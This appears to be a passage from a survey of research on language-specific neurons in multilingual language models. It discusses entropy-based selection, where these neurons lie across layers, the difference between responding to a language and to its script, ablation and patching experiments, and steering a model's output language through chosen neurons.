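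In Llama-2-70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons. Tang and colleagues give the number for each language:

| English | Vietnamese | Chinese | Japanese | French | Indonesian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 4,980 | 5,153 | 5,216 | 6,082 | 6,106 | 6,154 |

These numbers add up to about 34,500, with neurons that belong to several languages counted more than once. On average, a "language-specific" neuron belongs to one and a half languages. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, probably because the two languages share many characters.

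The researchers suggest that English has so few neurons because it dominated the training text and needs less dedicated support. Their figures for BLOOM-7B, a model trained on a more even mix of languages, partly support this. English made up 34% of its training text and has 445 neurons, while Indonesian made up 1.4% and has 2,823. But Vietnamese, at 3%, has only 551, so the amount of training text can't fully explain the counts.

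The English count can also be low even if many neurons process English, because LAPE counts only neurons that are active on English and mostly inactive on other languages. Neurons that also process French and Chinese have high entropy, so LAPE leaves them out. One would expect many such neurons in a model that relies on English in its middle layers.

### Where the neurons lie

Language neurons in Llama-2-70B are concentrated near the start and end of the network. Layer 2 has about 7,000, counting a neuron once for each language it responds to. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, after which the number rises to over 1,000 in each of the last four layers. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of the same text in different languages and found them most alike in the middle layers, where language neurons were rarest. This fits the three-stage account, in which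 languages share a space in the middle layers.

Not all other models show this U-shaped pattern. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two Aya-Expanse models with 21 languages, and found little activity in the early layers of any of them. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran the same procedure on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with the same six languages and still found different patterns, so the different texts and additional languages in *Language Arithmetics* may not fully explain the difference.

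| Model | Study | Where the language neurons lie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Tang and colleagues | Layer 2 and the upper layers |
| BLOOM-7B | Tang and colleagues | 27 in the first 15 layers together, about 1,800 in the last |
| Llama-2-7B | Namazifard and Galke | A main group in the upper layers and a smaller one at the bottom |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Namazifard and Galke | Upper layers only |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gurgurov and colleagues | Mostly layers 17–28, with a peak at 27–28 |
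| XGLM, smaller BLOOM models, Llama 2 | Kojima and colleagues | First few and last few layers |

Where language neurons are found also seems to depend on the method. LAPE finds almost none in the first half of BLOOM-7B, while the ranking by average precision finds them in the first few layers of smaller BLOOM models. Model size could explain some of the difference, but so could the ranking's wider definition of a neuron or its inclusion of neurons whose activation drops on a language.

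The upper layers are the only place where all these studies find language neurons. When Gurgurov and colleagues used the logit lens to read out a word from each layer of Llama 3.1, words in the target language also appeared mainly in the upper layers, from 25 to 30. The early group of language neurons is much less consistent across multilingual models, though Llama 2 and the Mistral-based mathematics model that Zhang and colleagues studied both have one.

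### Neurons that several languages share

Related languages share many language neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons that belong to both Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, which is 77% of the Dutch neurons and 59% of the Afrikaans ones.

Kojima and colleagues, on the other hand, report an overlap below 5% for every pair of languages. In the smallest XGLM model, each language has 2,000 neurons, and Chinese and Japanese share only 27. Two random sets of that size would share about 18. The overlap is low partly because of how they define the task. When the target is Chinese, Japanese texts count as wrong answers, so a neuron that responds equally to both languages scores only about 0.5 and is left out in favor of neurons that respond to Chinese alone. Also, no two of their six languages are as close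 as Swedish and Danish. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model represents the languages separately.

To find shared neurons on purpose, Zhang and colleagues changed the LAPE score. They subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy:

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathrm{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

A neuron that is very active in several languages can then be among the 1% selected despite its higher entropy. A neuron is classed as language-specific if its activation rate exceeds the threshold in one language, language-related if it does so in several, and general if it does so in all ten. This is a useful correction to the usual two-way split, although the categories still depend on the threshold.

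Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, challenge the idea of fixed language neurons more strongly. They gave BLOOMZ-7B the same inputs in ten languages, in tasks such as recalling facts and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each input, they checked whether each neuron was active on the last token in all ten languages, some, one or none. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all the inputs of a task. Similar languages also did not always share more neurons. In the upper layers, German shared about as many with Chinese as with French.

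The first result conflicts with LAPE less than it seems to. The selective neuron from the table above would count as French by any standard, with activation rates of 0.60 on French and 0.03 on each other language. But if it were tested on one token from each of ten languages, and its activations were independent across languages, it would be active only in French 0.60 × 0.97⁹ = 46% of the time. Over a hundred such tests, its category would almost certainly change. The result shows that a "French neuron" favours French on average and may well be inactive on a given French word, but not that such averages are meaningless.

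The study also found that neurons active in some but not all languages became more common as the number of languages rose from three to nine. Chance explains part of this increase. A neuron that fires at random half the time is active in either all or none of three languages 25% of the time, but in all or none of nine languages only 0.4% of the time. Counts of shared neurons are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of languages.

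### Language neurons and culture neurons

Text in a language also tends to be about the places where people speak it. A neuron that is more active on Danish Wikipedia might be responding to the language or to content about Denmark. To try to separate the two, Namazifard and Galke assembled 85.2 million tokens of text on the values, idioms, social norms and literature of six cultures, and applied the entropy method to cultures instead of languages. They then removed from each culture's neurons any that LAPE had already assigned to the matching language.

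On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons. The researchers conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language. The other 43.3% belong to both groups, so some of the neurons in a LAPE count might be responding to subject matter.

Neither share is easy to interpret, though. The cultural material includes German sentences such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"), so culture and language largely vary together in it, and it also differs from Wikipedia in genre. Two LAPE runs on different collections of ordinary text would presumably disagree somewhat too, and unless we know by how much, we can't tell how much of the 56.7% is due to culture.

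### What the 1% cut hides

The most quoted result of these studies, that about 1% of neurons are language-specific, comes from a setting of the method. Namazifard and Galke report 3,523 such neurons for Llama-2-7B and 4,588 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each total is 1% of the model's neurons, so the difference doesn't show that Llama 3.1 uses more neurons for language. Even if a model's neurons had only slight, accidental preferences for one language or another, LAPE would still return the 1% with the strongest preferences. The results worth comparing are how the selected neurons divide among languages and layers, because the 1% cutoff doesn't determine that.

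Fixing the entropy cut-off first and then counting the neurons below it would be more informative. One could set the cut-off by shuffling the texts' language labels and recording how low the entropy goes by chance. Even then, the count would leave out neurons with weak preferences. A neuron that is active on 50% of French tokens and 40% of both German and Chinese tokens has a LAPE of 1.09, almost the same as the 1.10 of a neuron with no preference. But its firing rates differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 220 independent neurons like it would together separate French from the other two languages by 3 standard deviations. That is enough to identify French from a single token 93% of the time, as accurately as code A or code B in the earlier example. Llama-2-70B has enough neurons for thousands of such groups. LAPE would discard every neuron in them, so its results aren't evidence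 against a distributed code.

*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati, 2026) reports language information outside the selected units in ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. The researchers gave the model text in eight other languages. Their version of LAPE assigned no units to English, French, German or Turkish, a few to Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and by far the most to Japanese. Probes on the same layers could still recover some information about all eight languages, including a moderate amount for English. The researchers warn that a small count doesn't mean the information is absent, since it may lie in units that several languages share.

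The units in this study were the 768 coordinates of the hidden state, which are less natural units than feed-forward neurons, and the model had never learned these languages. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about Llama. But the four languages without units are the four that use the Latin alphabet. A coordinate that responds to Latin letters is active for all four, which gives it a high entropy. Japanese is the only language in the set that uses its script, and its tokens also differ greatly from those of Persian.

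### Language or script?

The counts for Llama 3.1 support the same conclusion. Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but fewer than 400 each for Swedish and Danish. Languages in non-Latin scripts also shared very few neurons with those in the Latin alphabet. Chinese is common in training data, so a shortage of data alone can't explain the high counts. Either these languages require more language-specific neurons, or many of the neurons respond to the writing system.

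Transliteration can separate language from script because it changes the letters and keeps the words. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, took the same sentences in many languages and used a standard program to transliterate those in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, once with accent marks and once without. They then ran LAPE separately on the original and rewritten texts and compared the neurons it selected. A neuron that represents Hindi rather than its script should appear in both sets.

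Few neurons were in both the set for a language's usual script and the set for the same language rewritten in the Latin alphabet. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was typically below 0.3. The neurons for rewritten text also had almost no overlap with the English ones. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B and in two Gemma models from Google. Removing the accent marks from the rewritten Hindi changed most of the set, although both versions use the Latin alphabet. These neurons therefore seem to depend on spelling, or on the particular tokens that a spelling produces, rather than on script alone.

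Different spellings enter the model as different tokens, so the first layers are bound to respond differently. Verma and colleagues reply to this objection that the difference persists in the middle of the network, where the overlap peaks at about 0.3, around layer 9. This is only a partial answer, because two sets of 1,000 neurons with an overlap of 0.3 share about 460, so nearly half of the Hindi neurons at that depth could be the same in both alphabets.

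The rewritten text is also unusual because the program converts Hindi letter by letter, giving *karanā* for the verb people type as *karna*. The model has probably seen little text like it. The larger models could still translate it reasonably well, which shows that they understood it but not that they recognised it as ordinary Hindi. A test on Hindi as people type it would be more convincing.

In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the grammar. The selected neurons stayed much the same. This makes it unlikely that they track syntax, but it doesn't show whether they track vocabulary or language identity. Shuffled French is still recognisably French, so a neuron that represented the language itself should also respond to it.

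Some neurons did appear in both the original and the rewritten sets. Probes predicted properties of the languages, such as their family, syntax and sound system, better from these shared neurons than from neurons tied to a single script. The shared neurons are the best candidates for neurons that respond to a language regardless of script, but in most languages they are a minority of the neurons that LAPE selects.

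## Switching language neurons off

A neuron can fire on French text without being needed to process French. To test whether a model depends on particular neurons, researchers switch them off and measure which languages it handles worse.

### Damage by language in Llama 2

In an early test of this kind, Tang and colleagues (2024) zeroed the neurons that LAPE had assigned to one language and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in every language. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed the same pattern.

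They also had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10:

| Language of the answers | No neurons off | Random off | Chinese off | French off | Spanish off | Vietnamese off | Indonesian off | Japanese off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
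| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 1.84 |

Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. On average, a language's score fell by 1.39 points when its own neurons were off and by 0.63 when another language's were, so the drop was only about twice as large in the target language.

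Some of the damage to other languages occurs between related ones. Removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as low as removing the French neurons did. But removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the score for Spanish, an unrelated language, by 1.02 points, slightly more than the 0.96 points that Vietnamese itself lost.

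In one example, the model with its Chinese neurons turned off was asked in Chinese to describe the view from Everest. It switched from simplified to traditional characters, added an English translation of its first sentence, and wrote two of the five characters in the mountain's Chinese name as the Latin letters *my* and *ma*. The answer still made sense, so the model had kept much of its Chinese, but it no longer stuck to one language and script.

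### Finding neurons by removing them

LAPE selects neurons by how often they fire and tests whether they matter only afterward. Zhao and colleagues instead selected neurons by the effect of removing them. They defined a neuron's importance for a text as the distance its layer's output moves when the neuron's weights are set to zero. They counted a neuron as a French neuron if its importance exceeded a threshold on every document in a French collection.

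Removing millions of neurons one at a time would take too long, but for feed-forward neurons there is a shortcut. Neuron *k* adds its row of $W_{down}$ to the hidden state, multiplied by $h_k$, the product of its gate and up values. For a single token, removing the neuron therefore moves the output by exactly

$$\mathrm{Imp}_k = |h_k| \cdot \lVert W_{down}[k] \rVert$$

One run of the model gives this value for all the neurons in a layer, though the team used an approximation for attention. Unlike LAPE, the measure captures how strongly a neuron contributes, but only within its own layer. Later layers might cancel the contribution or never use it.

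The team tested the neurons on news summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. In Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama-2-7B, removing about 0.13% of the neurons lowered the average score from 26.6 to 0.37. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 26.7. Mistral's score collapsed in the same way.

This result is far more dramatic than Tang's, but it is less informative about language. The selection rule requires a neuron to matter for every French document, but not to matter less for English ones. In the team's own layer-by-layer tests, removing neurons from Vicuna's first eight layers lowered reading test scores by an average of 7.9 points in the non-English languages and only 0.5 in English. But removing the Spanish neurons from the middle layers lowered scores by 27.1 points in Spanish and 28.0 in English. When the researchers removed neurons from just the last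 layers, non-English summarization scores fell only from 26.6 to 25.7. The near-total collapse is therefore probably due in large part to neurons that the model also needs for English.

Zhao's team tested what happened when they spared the neurons that all the languages shared, about 0.02% of the total. This hardly changed the damage to Mistral's performance on mathematics problems, so those shared neurons did not cause it. However, the team left the middle attention layers out of this test, and removing neurons there had hurt English too.

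They also report that such neurons were largely absent from Chinese Llama, a Llama model with an enlarged vocabulary and extra training in Chinese. Its middle layers produced mostly Chinese words, whatever language the question was in. This evidence comes from decoding words at each layer, not from an ablation. Still, it suggests that whether a multilingual model has language neurons depends on how it was trained.

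### Zero is not a neutral value

Both teams removed neurons by zeroing them. In a Llama model, a neuron with a gate value of zero adds nothing to the hidden state. But the later layers were trained with the neuron's usual contribution, so its absence may be unusual for them. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can itself act as a strong signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, gate activations are positive only about a quarter of the time, so zero is higher than the usual value of most neurons.

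The common alternative is to replace the activation with its average over a set of texts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes whatever varies across those texts and keeps whatever is constant. An average over French texts alone would therefore erase the differences between French sentences but keep the neuron's signal that the text is French. To erase that signal, the average has to include texts in other languages.

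Researchers can also copy the activation from a different text, or search for the constant that harms the model least, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls optimal ablation. Results from different methods are hard to compare. For example, Verma and colleagues set the neurons from their word-shuffling experiment to zero but set those from their transliteration experiment to another language's average, so a difference in damage between the two sets could come from the method.

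### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, changes both the selection and the removal. For each neuron, the researchers recorded how its activation values are distributed in seven languages. They then measured the overlap between the distributions for each pair of languages *k* and *m*:

$$S[k,m] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_m(v)\big)\,dv$$

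Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ on text in language $k$. The overlap $S$ is 1 if the neuron's activations have the same distribution in both languages and 0 if the values in the two languages never coincide. If the two languages are equally common, someone guessing the language from a single activation can be right at most $1 - S/2$ of the time.

The next step splits the seven languages into two groups for each neuron. Of the 63 possible splits, the method keeps the one that makes the largest overlap between the groups as small as possible. If that overlap is below a cut-off, the neuron counts as a language neuron and belongs to the smaller group. It is a single-language neuron if that group contains one language and a shared neuron if it contains more. The cut-off for Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.40, so a selected neuron's activation on a single token is enough to distinguish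 its languages from any of the others with at least 80% accuracy.

This procedure can select neurons that LAPE misses, such as those that are always active or that become inactive for one language. In Llama-3.1-8B it selected 2,972 single-language and 654 shared neurons, while LAPE selected 4,587.

The researchers removed a French neuron by replacing its activation with its average activation over the other six languages, a method they call mean-patching. They selected the neurons using one sample of Wikipedia text and measured the damage on another sample and on translated sentences. The table gives the rise in loss per token on the Wikipedia text. A rise of 1 multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

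| Language | LAPE neurons | Zeroed | Patched | Single-language neurons | Zeroed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
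| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

With patching, each new neuron did 4.9 times as much damage as each of LAPE's, averaged over the languages. Damage to the other languages averaged 0.006, about one two-hundredth of the damage to the target. The result was most striking for English, where the older methods had found almost nothing to remove, but patching 188 neurons raised the loss by 1.47, more than quadrupling perplexity. Patching also raised the English loss by 1.49 in Llama-3.1-70B and by 1.84 in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for many languages.

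Chinese doesn't seem to be a true exception, because 376 of its 403 neurons (93.3%) also belong to at least one other language, most often Japanese. Patching the 232 neurons that belong only to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. So the model does depend on a small set of neurons for Chinese, but those neurons aren't exclusive to Chinese.

### What patching measures

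Much of the new neurons' advantage comes from how the researchers removed them. Patching the new set caused average damage of 1.20, compared with 0.57 for LAPE's larger set. Zeroing caused average damage of 0.37 for the new set and 0.41 for LAPE's.

The selected English neurons average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages, which explains the result for English. Zeroing one while the model processes English hardly changes its value, but patching sets it to a value typical of text in other languages. The later layers then receive evidence that the text isn't English, which can do more harm than removing information about the language. An average over mostly English text, like the text Llama trained on, would be close to 0.05 and would presumably do little harm. The figure of 1.47 is good evidence that the model uses these neurons, but it doesn't measure how much of its English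 ability the model would lose without them.

The same explanation doesn't work for Spanish. Its neurons average 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on the other languages, so zeroing and patching should have almost the same effect. Yet patching did eleven times as much damage. About 2% of the Spanish neurons, roughly a dozen, have a negative average on Spanish, and those few may cause most of the harm when patching switches them on. Alternatively, small shifts in hundreds of neurons may add up. The Spanish signal would be much more concentrated than the count of 616 suggests in the first case, and more spread out in the second. Patching only those dozen neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

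A language-switching test supports the idea that the quiet English neurons signal a move away from English. The researchers split the English neurons by whether their average value on English was positive or negative. While the model generated text, they set the original language's neurons to their average over other languages, and the desired language's neurons to their usual values for that language. They then checked the output with a language identifier.

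| English neurons changed | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| 61 from LAPE | 1% | 97% |
| 68 with positive averages | 15% | 96% |
| All with negative averages | 75% | 71% |
| Top 68 with negative averages | 76% | 43% |

The neurons with negative averages were much better at moving the output out of English, and those with positive averages were better at moving it into English. Group size doesn't explain the difference, since 68 of the negative neurons worked as well as all of them for leaving English. The high scores for switching into English are weaker evidence, because these models often drift into English anyway. The researchers describe the two groups as having separate functions. A simpler reading is that both carry the same signal with opposite signs, and that each has the most effect when the intervention turns it on.

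To test whether any change of this size would do the same damage, the researchers shifted random neurons from the same layers, each by as many of its own standard deviations as the language neuron it replaced. The loss rose by 0.013 on average, about 1% of the 1.198 rise from shifting the language neurons, and it rose equally in the target language and the others. This control is strong but imperfect, because a shift of two standard deviations may move the hidden state much less in one neuron than in another, and random shifts partly cancel while shifts in language neurons may all push the same way. But those differences alone can't easily explain a nearly hundredfold gap.

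### Most reading ability survives

The damage looks smaller on tasks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.0% on Belebele, a set of reading questions with four answers each, which is 22 points above chance. Patching a language's own neurons lowered the score by 4.94 points on average, or 22% of that margin, while patching LAPE's neurons lowered it by 2.75 points. Chinese reduces the new method's average drop because almost all Chinese neurons are in the shared set, but the other six languages still lost only 5.7 points on average.

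Reading scores hold up even though text prediction gets much worse, partly because of how the answers were scored. The researchers added up the log-probabilities of the words in each answer and took the highest total as the model's choice. All four answers are in the same language, so if the model becomes less likely to produce French in general, all four totals fall and the ranking can stay the same. Accuracy fell more on mathematics problems that required the model to write out its reasoning, by 12.0 points in English, 11.6 in French and 15.2 in Japanese. The neurons may therefore matter more for writing a language than for understanding it.

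Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, raise a sharper doubt about LAPE. They zeroed its neurons in Llama-2-7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They then compared these neurons with a set of their own, chosen by relevance. Their method starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing the credit for it among the neurons. It selects the neurons whose credit in one language is concentrated in occasional large values. With the Vietnamese neurons off, the scores were:

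| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Random, same number | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| By relevance, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Removing LAPE's neurons did no more harm than removing random ones. Removing the neurons that the relevance method selected for Vietnamese eliminated the model's entire margin above the 25% expected from guessing in Vietnamese, but also about two thirds of that margin in Chinese and half in English. The English score fell to 34.8%, the same as when Le and Li removed the neurons selected for English. For Chinese, removing the method's neurons lowered the score to 33.1%, while removing random ones lowered it further, to 31.7%. The method therefore finds neurons that matter a great deal to the model but are at best modestly specific to one language.

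Le and Li's results also conflict with Tang's on written answers. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the score for Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 7.3, and removing the Chinese ones lowered the score for Chinese answers from 6.8 to 6.7. Tang's team saw large drops, but in a model ten times the size and without chat training. Le and Li also chose the neurons using the base model, and some may no longer have had the same role in the chat model.

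### Where the remaining ability might be

The surviving ability could rest on backup neurons, on many weak neurons or on strong neurons that the search missed. Reading skill may also never have been specific to one language. Cui and colleagues found support for this last possibility. After they removed the weights that mattered across languages, probes recovered less information about sentence structure in English, Chinese and French.

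Small groups of neurons can compensate for the loss of one member. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that work together on the pattern of *an* before a vowel. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's predictions. Studies that test one language neuron at a time could miss such a group.

The distribution-aware results may show the same thing. The researchers divided their single-language neurons into 989 that LAPE had also found and 1,983 that it had missed. Patching the first group raised the loss by 0.265 and patching the second raised it by 0.295, but patching both together raised it by 1.20, about twice the sum of 0.56. Each group may therefore have compensated for the other when only one was patched. But loss also tends to grow faster once the correct word is no longer clearly the most probable,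 so a large number of independent neurons with small effects could produce the same pattern.

The split also shows that LAPE missed important neurons. Switching off the 1,983 it missed did nearly three times as much damage as switching off the 3,598 that only LAPE had selected. The new method may also have missed some, because its cut-off, like LAPE's, excludes neurons with weak language preferences, which may matter in large numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also suggests that many neurons are involved. In a task about antonyms in several languages, it found numerous language-specific neurons throughout the model, but none that controlled the output language on its own.

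### The curve that would decide

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing neurons in order of importance and plotting the damage against the number removed. This plot is called an ablation curve or dose-response curve. As with codes A and B, damage levels off early if a few neurons carry the language and keeps growing if many weak ones do. If the model has backups, the curve stays flat until the last copy is gone, then rises suddenly. If the ranking missed important neurons, the curve levels off while the model can still do the task, then rises again when researchers re-rank the neurons in the damaged model and remove more.

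In an early test on French, Tang's team raised the share of neurons they selected and switched off from zero to 10%. Perplexity rose markedly for French, and Spanish was the only other language much affected. But perplexity alone can't show how well the model could still understand French.

*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) measures how performance on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code worsens as more neurons are zeroed. For each of the four, the researchers ranked neurons by the share of their activity that fell on it. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons, from 0.5% to 20% of all neurons, in three models, including Llama-3.2-3B, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The damage rose steeply up to 2% and was nearly flat from 5%. In Mistral-7B, zeroing 0.5% of the neurons raised the loss on Chinese by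 6.09, zeroing 2% raised it by 8.58, and zeroing 5% raised it by 9.03. Other languages were almost unaffected at 2%. English had the shallowest curve in all three models, which the researchers take as a sign that English is spread through the network.

These curves look like strong evidence for a concentrated code, at least in Spanish and Chinese, but there are reasons for caution:

- The flat part may be a ceiling. Guessing at random from Mistral's vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4, so a model whose loss has risen by 9 has hardly any predictive ability left to destroy.
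- Subtracting the random baseline can hide further damage. Removing a fifth of the network at random presumably does a lot of harm too, and a flat difference between two rising curves doesn't mean that the damage has stopped.
- The English text came from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese came from a collection of translations, so some of the neurons may respond to the kind of text.
- The paper gives two figures for the average share of the maximum damage reached at 2%, 94% in its introduction and 72% in its results. The second leaves much more room for weaker neurons.

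The distribution-aware study also varied the cut-off for selecting neurons in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Loosening it from 1% to 5% increased the number of selected neurons from 2,784 to 12,444, but the average damage from patching the single-language ones rose only from 1.40 to 1.64. That loss is well short of random guessing, so a ceiling is less likely to explain why the damage levelled off. The small increase suggests that the strongest neurons account for most of the effect this method can produce, though patching also changes weaker neurons' activations less.

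All three curves measure how well a model predicts text. Studying the reading ability that survives would require a reading comprehension test such as Belebele. Researchers would remove a language's neurons in growing numbers, rank the remaining neurons again after each step, and plot the scores in that language and in the others, using random removals for comparison. If French reading scores fell to chance after a few thousand neurons were removed while English scores held steady, the earlier searches would have missed neurons. If French scores declined slowly over tens of thousands of removals, still with little effect on English, the ability would be spread over many French-leaning neurons. If French scores could fall only together with English scores, the two languages would share the surviving ability.

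## Changing a model's language behaviour through chosen neurons

Switching neurons off tests whether a model depends on them. Researchers also test whether a few neurons are enough to change its language behaviour. For example, they raise the activations of a few French neurons, or train only those neurons, and check whether the model writes French or gets better at it.

These two outcomes require neurons with different roles. A group of neurons could act as a switch for French, making the output French while the language's vocabulary and grammar lie elsewhere in the network, much as a light switch controls a lamp without producing light. Neurons that held the vocabulary and grammar themselves would be a store.

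### First results in Llama 2

Llama-2-70B often replies in the wrong language, usually English. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by taking the neurons that LAPE had assigned to the question's language and raising their activations to their average for that language. GPT-4 again graded the answers.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
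| Right language, before | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Right language, after | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Quality, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Quality, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

The share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian more than doubled, but the quality score rose by only 0.12. Vietnamese answers got slightly worse. This is also an easy case, because the question already shows which language to answer in. In a harder example, the team switched off the Spanish neurons, switched on the Chinese ones and asked in Spanish how to manage time better. The model answered in fluent Chinese, except that its first word was the English "Time".

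For each language, Kojima and colleagues used the 2,000 neurons their ranking had selected, 1,000 with high activation on that language and 1,000 with low activation. They fixed each neuron at its median value for that language and had each model write 100 texts without a prompt. The average share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9% to 88% in a small XGLM model and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama-2-7B.

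In Llama, fixing only the first 1,000 Chinese neurons produced Chinese 2% of the time, and fixing only the second 1,000 produced it 4% of the time. Fixing both groups produced it 50% of the time. This would be expected if each group moves the model part of the way towards Chinese and only both together move it far enough to switch. Adding neurons helped up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, but beyond that the text became incoherent.

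### When the prompt names a language

Kojima's team also asked Llama-2-7B to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming the language. Without intervention, the model hardly ever produced any of the five target languages. When the team held the German neurons at fixed values, the model wrote German 66% of the time, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. Fixing the Chinese neurons made the model write Chinese 76% of the time.

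When the prompt named German as the output language, fixing the neurons lost most of its effect on which language the model produced. Fixing the French, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese neurons produced those languages in at most 3% of cases. Fixing the German neurons, which were no longer needed, lowered the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4. Prompts that named Japanese were the exception, because fixing the Chinese neurons still turned 96% of the output into Chinese. Japanese and Chinese neurons overlap more than usual in this model.

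The researchers suggest that naming German activates the German neurons, which offset the others. The instruction could also act through attention, or through neurons that ranked too low to be selected. Either way, the 2,000 chosen neurons usually determine the output language only when the prompt leaves it open.

### Adding to activations instead of replacing them

Fixing a neuron at one value erases anything it was signalling about the text at hand. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues add to the activation instead:

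$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the current activation of neuron *i* and $b_i$ is its average activation on the target language. Researchers can also set the activations of the source language's neurons to zero.

The first task used six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. The prompts included no instruction about which language to answer in. When the model was asked "Comment tu t'appelles?" with the activations of the Korean neurons raised, it replied in Korean that its name was Kim Min-su. The table gives the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B over all pairs of languages, using the 1% or the 5% of neurons with the strongest language preferences.

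| Change to the target's neurons | 1%, source left on | 1%, source off | 5%, source left on | 5%, source off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the target average | 30.5% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the target average | 23.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the target average minus the average for other languages | 28.5% | 40.5% | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Addition worked better than replacement in every column. Moving from 1% to 5% increased the number of Chinese neurons from 681 to 2,286 and of Danish neurons from 431 to 3,344, but raised the overall success rate by only 13 points. The strongest neurons therefore account for most of the effect, although thousands of weaker ones add to it. Even the best setting failed almost half the time, most often for languages that are probably rare in the training data.

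The other four tasks were translation, finding answers in a passage (XQuAD), answering reading questions (Belebele), and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (XNLI). The team tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo on these tasks while raising the activation of one language's neurons at a time. Most scores stayed about the same or rose modestly, by up to 10–20%. Translation and XQuAD improved more consistently than the other two, and activating a related language's neurons more strongly often helped too.

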